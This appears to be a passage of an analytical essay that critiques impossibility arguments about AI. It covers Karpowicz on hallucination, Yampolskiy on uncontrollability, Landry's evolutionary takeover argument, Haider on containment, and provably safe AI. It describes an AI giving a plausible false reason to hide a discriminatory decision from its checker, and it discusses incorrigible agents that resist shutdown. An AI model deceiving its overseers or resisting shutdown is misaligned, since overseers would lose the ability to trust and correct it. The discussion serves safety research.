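| Only the second | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

If the facts are different, each component adds one to the value, so the value splits and the payments can balance. If the facts are the same, the value does not split, because each component adds one on its own in the first three rows but the two together add only one, not two, in the last row. In this case, no choice of payments can be truthful, optimal and balanced.

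Karpowicz calls knowledge "contested" when it has this effect. In his simplest model, that happens when all the components share at least one relevant fact. Three components that share facts only in pairs do not meet this condition.

"Contested" is misleading here because the components in the table agree. The conflict arises from knowledge that the model stores several times, so the theorem does not seem to explain the most familiar hallucinations, such as an invented birthday.

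### What Karpowicz does not prove

The paper acknowledges that its proof never uses participation, since the other three properties already conflict. It also acknowledges that the conflict disappears if the model can give an answer that states all the relevant truth it could derive, because that answer is best whatever the components report. The conflict also disappears if honesty has to be the best strategy only on average. Economists have known how to balance the payments in that case since 1979, and Kenneth Arrow was one of those who showed how.

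It is harder for the theory to say whether the payments need to balance. In a real auction, somebody has to cover any shortfall, but a neural network has no money. Karpowicz treats balanced payments as a guard against invented information and suggests that attention could serve as the currency, but he calls this a proposal and "not an established identity". Until somebody establishes it, a deficit in the auction is not evidence that a model has invented information.

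Two further theorems use probabilities instead of payments. Suppose one component gives the word that actually comes next a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and the model averages them to get 0.5. The usual penalty in training is minus the logarithm of the probability given to that word. The two components' penalties average 0.916, but the combined forecast's penalty is 0.693. Karpowicz calls the difference of 0.223 "excess confidence". The label fits poorly here, since the combined forecast is less confident about the word than the first component. The difference is zero if both components give the word the same probability.

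The last theorem is closer to a real language model, whose components add up scores before the model turns the total into probabilities. Under Karpowicz's accounting, a gap then always appears. But he notes that its size depends on how an analyst divides the model into components, so redrawing the boundaries changes the gap without changing the model's output. Karpowicz accepts that the gap therefore cannot show whether an answer is true, and says that excess confidence can accompany a correct answer.

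The 2025 version of the paper claimed a conflict for every language model that combines knowledge in a non-trivial way. The 2026 revision also requires the knowledge to be contested and "asserts nothing unconditional about every LLM or every query". Karpowicz leaves experiments on real models to later work.

The revision also contains a more practical result about checking answers against a fixed body of evidence. If an answer makes finitely many claims, and a program can decide whether each claim follows from the evidence, then a program can check whether the evidence supports the whole answer. This check does not establish whether the answer is true. A model that says the capital of Australia is Canberra is right, even if the documents it received do not mention the capital. A model that repeats a document's claim that water boils at 100°C at every altitude has support for its answer, but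 the answer is false, since water boils at about 70°C on the summit of Everest.

Karpowicz compares his theorems with Gödel's, but he writes that they are "not reductions to, corollaries of, or of the same scope as" them. He is equally cautious about his comparisons with physics and with social choice, where he mentions Arrow. He lists Turing's result but derives nothing from it. His proofs do not depend on these analogies. The auction theorem rests on Green and Laffont's work on payments, and Arrow's conditions do not involve payments.

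## The argument from many impossibility results to uncontrollable AI

Arrow's theorem and Turing's result each leave room for AI systems that people can control. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that no room is left once we add the impossibility results of other fields. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and answers that it cannot. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself:

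1. To control such a system, people would have to solve a number of sub-problems.
2. Researchers have proved that some of these sub-problems are unsolvable.
3. Therefore nobody can control such a system.

The evidence for the second step comes from thirteen fields, including control theory, social choice, computer science, physics and astronomy. The astronomy result is that nobody can be certain a message from aliens is harmless. Arrow's theorem appears only in a quotation from Eckersley, without its conditions, and Turing's result appears mainly through Rice's theorem. Yampolskiy concludes that a solution to the control problem "would imply that multiple established results are wrong".

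### An order that nobody can obey

Yampolskiy offers his own proof before turning to other fields. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym because it has decided that exercise would be good for them.

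Against explicit control, he imagines the order "Disobey!" A system that obeys this order disobeys it, and vice versa, so no system can obey every possible order. But Brcic and Yampolskiy later pointed out that the proof applies equally to people, and even to a person's control over themselves. They list the result as proved only "under degenerate conditions". Soldiers can't obey this order either, but that doesn't mean their army is out of control, and a car that responds to it with "I can't do that" is no danger to anyone.

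Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by claiming that a superintelligent adviser would need different values from ours to be very useful. It would then have to impose its values on us or replace us with people who share them. But an adviser could be useful by sharing our values and knowing more facts. Patients, for example, go to doctors who share their goal of getting well and know more medicine. Yampolskiy regards the other two kinds of control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

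### Whether control requires the impossible

The three-step argument is valid. If controlling a superintelligence requires solving an unsolvable problem, nobody can control one. But this is a reduction, so Yampolskiy must show that anyone who could control a superintelligence could also solve that problem.

Suppose a company builds one superintelligence that reliably does what its owners want. This would not contradict Rice's theorem, because it would not give anyone a way to test every possible program for safety. It would not contradict Arrow's theorem either, because it would not produce an aggregation rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions. For humanity as a whole to be in control, people would need some way to make joint decisions, but they could use a rule that violates IIA, as they already do in elections. Yampolskiy has even proposed avoiding joint decisions through "personal universes",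 simulated worlds that each follow one person's values.

He accepts part of this reply for Rice's theorem, and he notes that the containment theorem covers only arbitrary programs. He agrees that, in theory, researchers can design a particular AI system to be safe and need not handle an arbitrary one, but he doubts that they will in practice. A leading machine learning conference may have 10,000 attendees, he writes, while a safety workshop there may have 100. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as the rest, they have about a 9 per cent chance of building the first human-level AI, which leaves a 91 per cent chance of "an arbitrary AI".

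Conference attendance is a weak basis for such a forecast. More importantly, the meaning of "arbitrary" has changed. In Rice's theorem, it means that a checker must handle every program. An AI system whose developers ignored safety is still one particular program, and the theorem does not rule out finding out whether it is safe. The system may well be dangerous, though careless engineering would be the cause.

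Results from control theory have a similar gap. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby showed that a regulator cannot work perfectly if it detects disturbances only through the errors they cause. A thermostat of this kind responds to a draught only after the room has cooled slightly. If it kept the temperature exactly constant, it would have no information to act on, but it can still keep the room comfortable. Ashby's result becomes an argument that AI cannot be controlled only if even a small error would be fatal, or if errors would grow faster than anyone could correct them.

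Yampolskiy's proof that superintelligence is unpredictable has the same limitation. If a person could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, he argues, that person would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But people often predict one feature of a decision without predicting the decision. A beginner can't predict a chess champion's next move but can be confident that it will be legal. Brcic and Yampolskiy concede that the proof allows imperfect predictions that are good enough, and ask how much predictability is sufficient.

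### When imperfect control is not enough

To get from imperfect control to no control, Yampolskiy needs the further premise that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where existential impacts are concerned. A mistake that kills everyone cannot be corrected, and he thinks every security system eventually fails. For example, if a system had a 1 per cent chance of losing its original goals each time it modified itself, it would have a 63 per cent chance of losing them within a hundred modifications.

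This is the best part of Yampolskiy's case, because small risks do add up, though not necessarily to certainty. If the first modification carried a 1 per cent risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never reach 2 per cent. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, one version of a real impossibility proof would show that no AI can keep its goals through many rounds of self-modification with a cumulative probability of failure that people can know in advance to be low. None of the theorems Yampolskiy collects shows this. He also ends his paper by saying that we can make AI "safer in proportion to our efforts", which makes sense only if partial safety is possible.

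Whether thirteen obstacles are worse than one depends on how they combine. If control needed thirteen independent safeguards, each 95 per cent likely to work, all of them would work only about half the time. But if any one of three such safeguards were enough, all three would fail only once in 8,000 cases. A superintelligence might defeat all the safeguards in the same way, so the assumption of independence could be badly wrong. The theorems do not give these probabilities, so a longer list of theorems does not, without them, make the conclusion more certain.

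Yampolskiy also argues that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks control is possible. That is a reasonable demand of a company that wants to build something dangerous, but the lack of a proof that a problem can be solved doesn't show that it is unsolvable. He still supports safety research. He asks for more funding, suggests combining powerful but narrow AI systems instead of building one general system, and wants people to consider limited moratoriums. He also quotes Lipton's advice to look for methods that an impossibility proof doesn't cover.

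### Five kinds of impossibility

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey is more cautious. It sorts impossibility results into five categories, according to what causes the limit:

| Category | Cause of the limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Algorithms and formal systems cannot settle every question of some kind | Turing's result, Rice's theorem, the containment theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes can produce the same observations | Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour |
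| Induction | Many explanations fit a limited amount of experience | Predicting what rational opponents will do |
| Trade-offs | Several aims cannot all be achieved in full | Arrow's theorem, the fairness and clustering theorems |
| Intractability | Finding the answer would take too much time or memory | Learning some functions from examples |

The categories call for different responses. Indistinguishability requires an extra assumption, because more data will not help. Someone who loses a game of chess may have played badly or may have wanted to lose, and an observer cannot tell which by watching the game again without assuming, for example, that people usually try to win. With a trade-off, people have to decide what to give up. With intractability, they can look for an approximation or wait for faster computers. Yampolskiy's cumulative argument draws on all five categories, but a limit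 on what people can infer about preferences does not make a limit on what algorithms can decide any stricter.

The survey itself found that some theorems do not apply widely because they are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions. One is the theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy had used it in 2020 to argue that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. The survey explains that the theorem is about optimal regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. It also says that the claim that AI decisions cannot be explained is unproved, because the argument for it depends on treating an explanation as a mathematical proof.

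Brcic and Yampolskiy add some results of their own, with sketched proofs. The most practical is about explanations. An explanation has to be simpler than the calculation behind a decision, so several explanations may fit the same decision. A bank's AI system that rejected a customer because of her race could give low income as the reason, provided her income was also too low. Someone who saw only the decision and the explanation could not tell that race was the real reason. The more accurately the system models the person checking it, the more easily it can produce an excuse that will satisfy them. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that people already do this in courts and in politics.

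Although they rule out perfect guarantees of safety, they think that probabilistic ones are possible. They leave open how high the probability should be.

### A proof as a reason to stop

Some people want a proof that alignment is impossible because it might persuade governments to stop the development of very capable AI. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a prize of about $10 million for a proof that nobody can ever guarantee human control as AI becomes more and more intelligent. The title refers to a calculation by Manhattan Project physicists to find out whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. If the answer had been yes, the post argues, countries could have secured the world's uranium and punished anyone who tried to enrich it.

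One commenter objected that a result like Turing's would not be enough, because people need only one AI system that they can show to be aligned, not a test that works for every system. A useful impossibility proof would have to show that nobody can verify any aligned system, and the commenter knew of no problem for which such a result had been proved. Even such a proof might not stop a developer who was 99.9 per cent certain that a system was safe. If governments already insisted on mathematical certainty, campaigners would have won most of the political battle before anyone proved such certainty impossible.

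Another commenter defended the idea by suggesting that an aligned system might have to predict its own effects on the world, which might be impossible in general. Every powerful AI might then be a time bomb with an unknown trigger. The first commenter replied with a trivial program that repeatedly changes its own code and changes it back, for ever, and provably stays within strict limits. The defender thought this case was too special to matter, but one counterexample refutes the claim that no self-modifying program can stay within known limits. A better version of the claim would have to specify what a powerful system does that the trivial program does not.

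A third, political objection was that a chief executive faced with such a proof could tell the Senate that its assumptions did not apply to the company's own system. It seems likely that an executive would say this, and in some cases it would be true. The comparison with the bomb is also misleading. If the physicists had found that the atmosphere would ignite, they would have known that the bomb would kill everyone, but a proof that nobody can guarantee control of an AI would not show that anyone will lose control of it.

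Remmelt (2023), in *The Control Problem*, relies less on computability and more on evolution. The argument, which comes from Forrest Landry, is about AI machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without people:

1. The machinery has countless side effects on its surroundings. It cannot keep track of them all, because any equipment it uses to monitor them has side effects too.
2. Some side effects help the components that cause them to survive or spread, so these components become more common.
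3. Hardware needs different conditions from human bodies. Making it requires extreme temperatures, for example, and once made it can tolerate a wider range of them.
4. The machinery therefore gradually changes the Earth to suit itself, until people can no longer live there. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

A commenter under *The Control Problem* asked why this outcome was logically necessary, since the machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with. The commenter found the evolutionary perspective valuable but thought the claim to have shown that the problem is unsolvable "detracts from its value".

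That criticism is fair. The first step may be true, but people manage many things without tracking every effect. A city can measure air quality and close a factory without following each particle of smoke. Remmelt would reply that errors in controlling AI build up over time, and that a system cannot correct effects it never detects. Whether correction could keep up with the harmful effects depends on how fast they grow and how easy they are to notice, and a purely logical argument cannot settle that.

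In a later post, *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, Remmelt (2025) asks optimists to explain their claim. He notes that they often rely on analogies, such as that engineers have solved other problems that once seemed impossible. He has a point, because an analogy with aeroplanes doesn't prove that alignment is possible, though analogies with Turing's theorem don't prove it impossible either.

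### Moving resources away from complete containment

Haider draws a more moderate conclusion in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*. She argues that five constraints rule out complete control: incompleteness, indeterminacy, incorrigibility, unverifiability and incomputability. She concludes that people should spend their time and money on detecting and limiting harmful behaviour instead. Two of the constraints are familiar, since incompleteness here depends on the order "Disobey!" and incomputability depends on the containment theorem. Indeterminacy is the claim that no set of rules can capture morality, which many philosophers accept but nobody has proved.

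The case for unverifiability uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. A consistent formal system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. Haider imagines an AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good, and which is considering building a more powerful successor that follows the same rule. One way to approve the successor would be to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents Deep Thought 1.0 from doing so in general, even if the successor reasons exactly as it does.

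But Deep Thought 1.0 could prove something narrower without having to trust all of its successor's reasoning, for instance that the successor can never use more than a certain amount of electricity. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, just as Turing's result did not prevent engineers from verifying the seL4 kernel.

Incorrigibility means that an AI resists correction or being switched off. Haider cites work by Nate Soares and colleagues, who studied an agent designed to be indifferent to whether people shut it down. Such an agent has no reason to accept even a small loss to ensure that people can also shut down the systems it builds. This is a serious flaw in one design, but it does not prove that every design is flawed.

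Her recommendations include monitoring systems while they run, keeping people involved in decisions, and using formal verification where it helps. These are sensible whether complete containment is impossible or only very expensive, so one can agree with them without accepting all five constraints.

### Letting AI systems check one another

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) also starts from the claim that full alignment is mathematically impossible, citing Turing and Gödel. It proposes "agentic neurodivergence", in which AI systems with different or partly overlapping goals compete. Hector Zenil and colleagues published this argument in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible*, one system might try to produce the best outcomes, another follow rules whatever the consequences,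 and a third prioritize accuracy. They would cooperate where their goals overlapped and obstruct one another elsewhere, so none could pursue a dangerous goal unchecked.

Zenil and colleagues tested the idea in ten debates between language models on ethical topics such as euthanasia. One group combined ChatGPT and LLaMA with a person who tried to disrupt any consensus. The other used smaller open models, some of which were told to argue against the prevailing view. The first group mostly kept its opinions. The second changed its opinions more often and produced more than twelve clusters of ideas, compared with just a few in the first.

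ScienceBlog points out that ten debates do not test AI systems that run infrastructure or make medical decisions. The experiment also measured variety of opinion, not safety. A group of models that considers many plans may reject a bad one or produce a worse one. The two groups also used different models and different kinds of provocation, so it is hard to know what caused the difference in their results.

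The theoretical argument has a deeper problem, which is that a group of interacting AI systems is itself a program, since one computer can run several programs in turn and pass messages between them. If undecidability made it impossible to align a single system, it would also make it impossible to guarantee that a group stays in balance. The systems might cooperate against people, or one might defeat the rest. Yampolskiy, unlike Zenil and colleagues, thinks that several AIs are harder to make safe than one. Separate powers restrain each other in many governments, so the proposal may still be worth testing, but the evidence for it would have to come from experience with groups of AI systems.

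### Choosing what to build

Impossibility results can also help developers choose a design. Aran Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much people and AI systems must communicate to reach approximate agreement on a list of objectives. He proves that the minimum grows with the number of objectives and the number of participants, however rational the participants are. He concludes that developers should concentrate on a smaller set of values that people can agree on instead of trying to encode all human values.

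Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that developers should build systems that they can prove safe. They want AI to find the programs and the proofs of their safety, because a proof can be very difficult to find and still easy to check. People would then need to trust only a simple proof checker, not the AI that wrote the proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes three parts that a safety guarantee needs. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in that model.

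Turing's result does not prevent developers from building a provably safe AI, because they can discard any design for which they cannot find a proof. The world model is a bigger obstacle. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a safety proof would still hold after the next revision of physics. A more ordinary worry is that nobody has a complete model of how people will react to what an AI tells them. Yampolskiy also quotes a warning that if developers allow for every possible reaction, verification tools will report so many nonexistent faults that the results become useless.

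These objections are strong against a proof that an AI system will never harm anyone, but weaker against a proof that it cannot open a particular valve or read a particular file, which requires modeling only a small part of the world. Yampolskiy also quotes Jilk, who has studied the limits of verifying AI, on a component that restricts a system's actions to a permitted set. Jilk considers this only "marginally more feasible" than verifying the system itself, but notes that it would work equally well for systems whose reasoning nobody understands. Someone would still have to decide which actions to permit.
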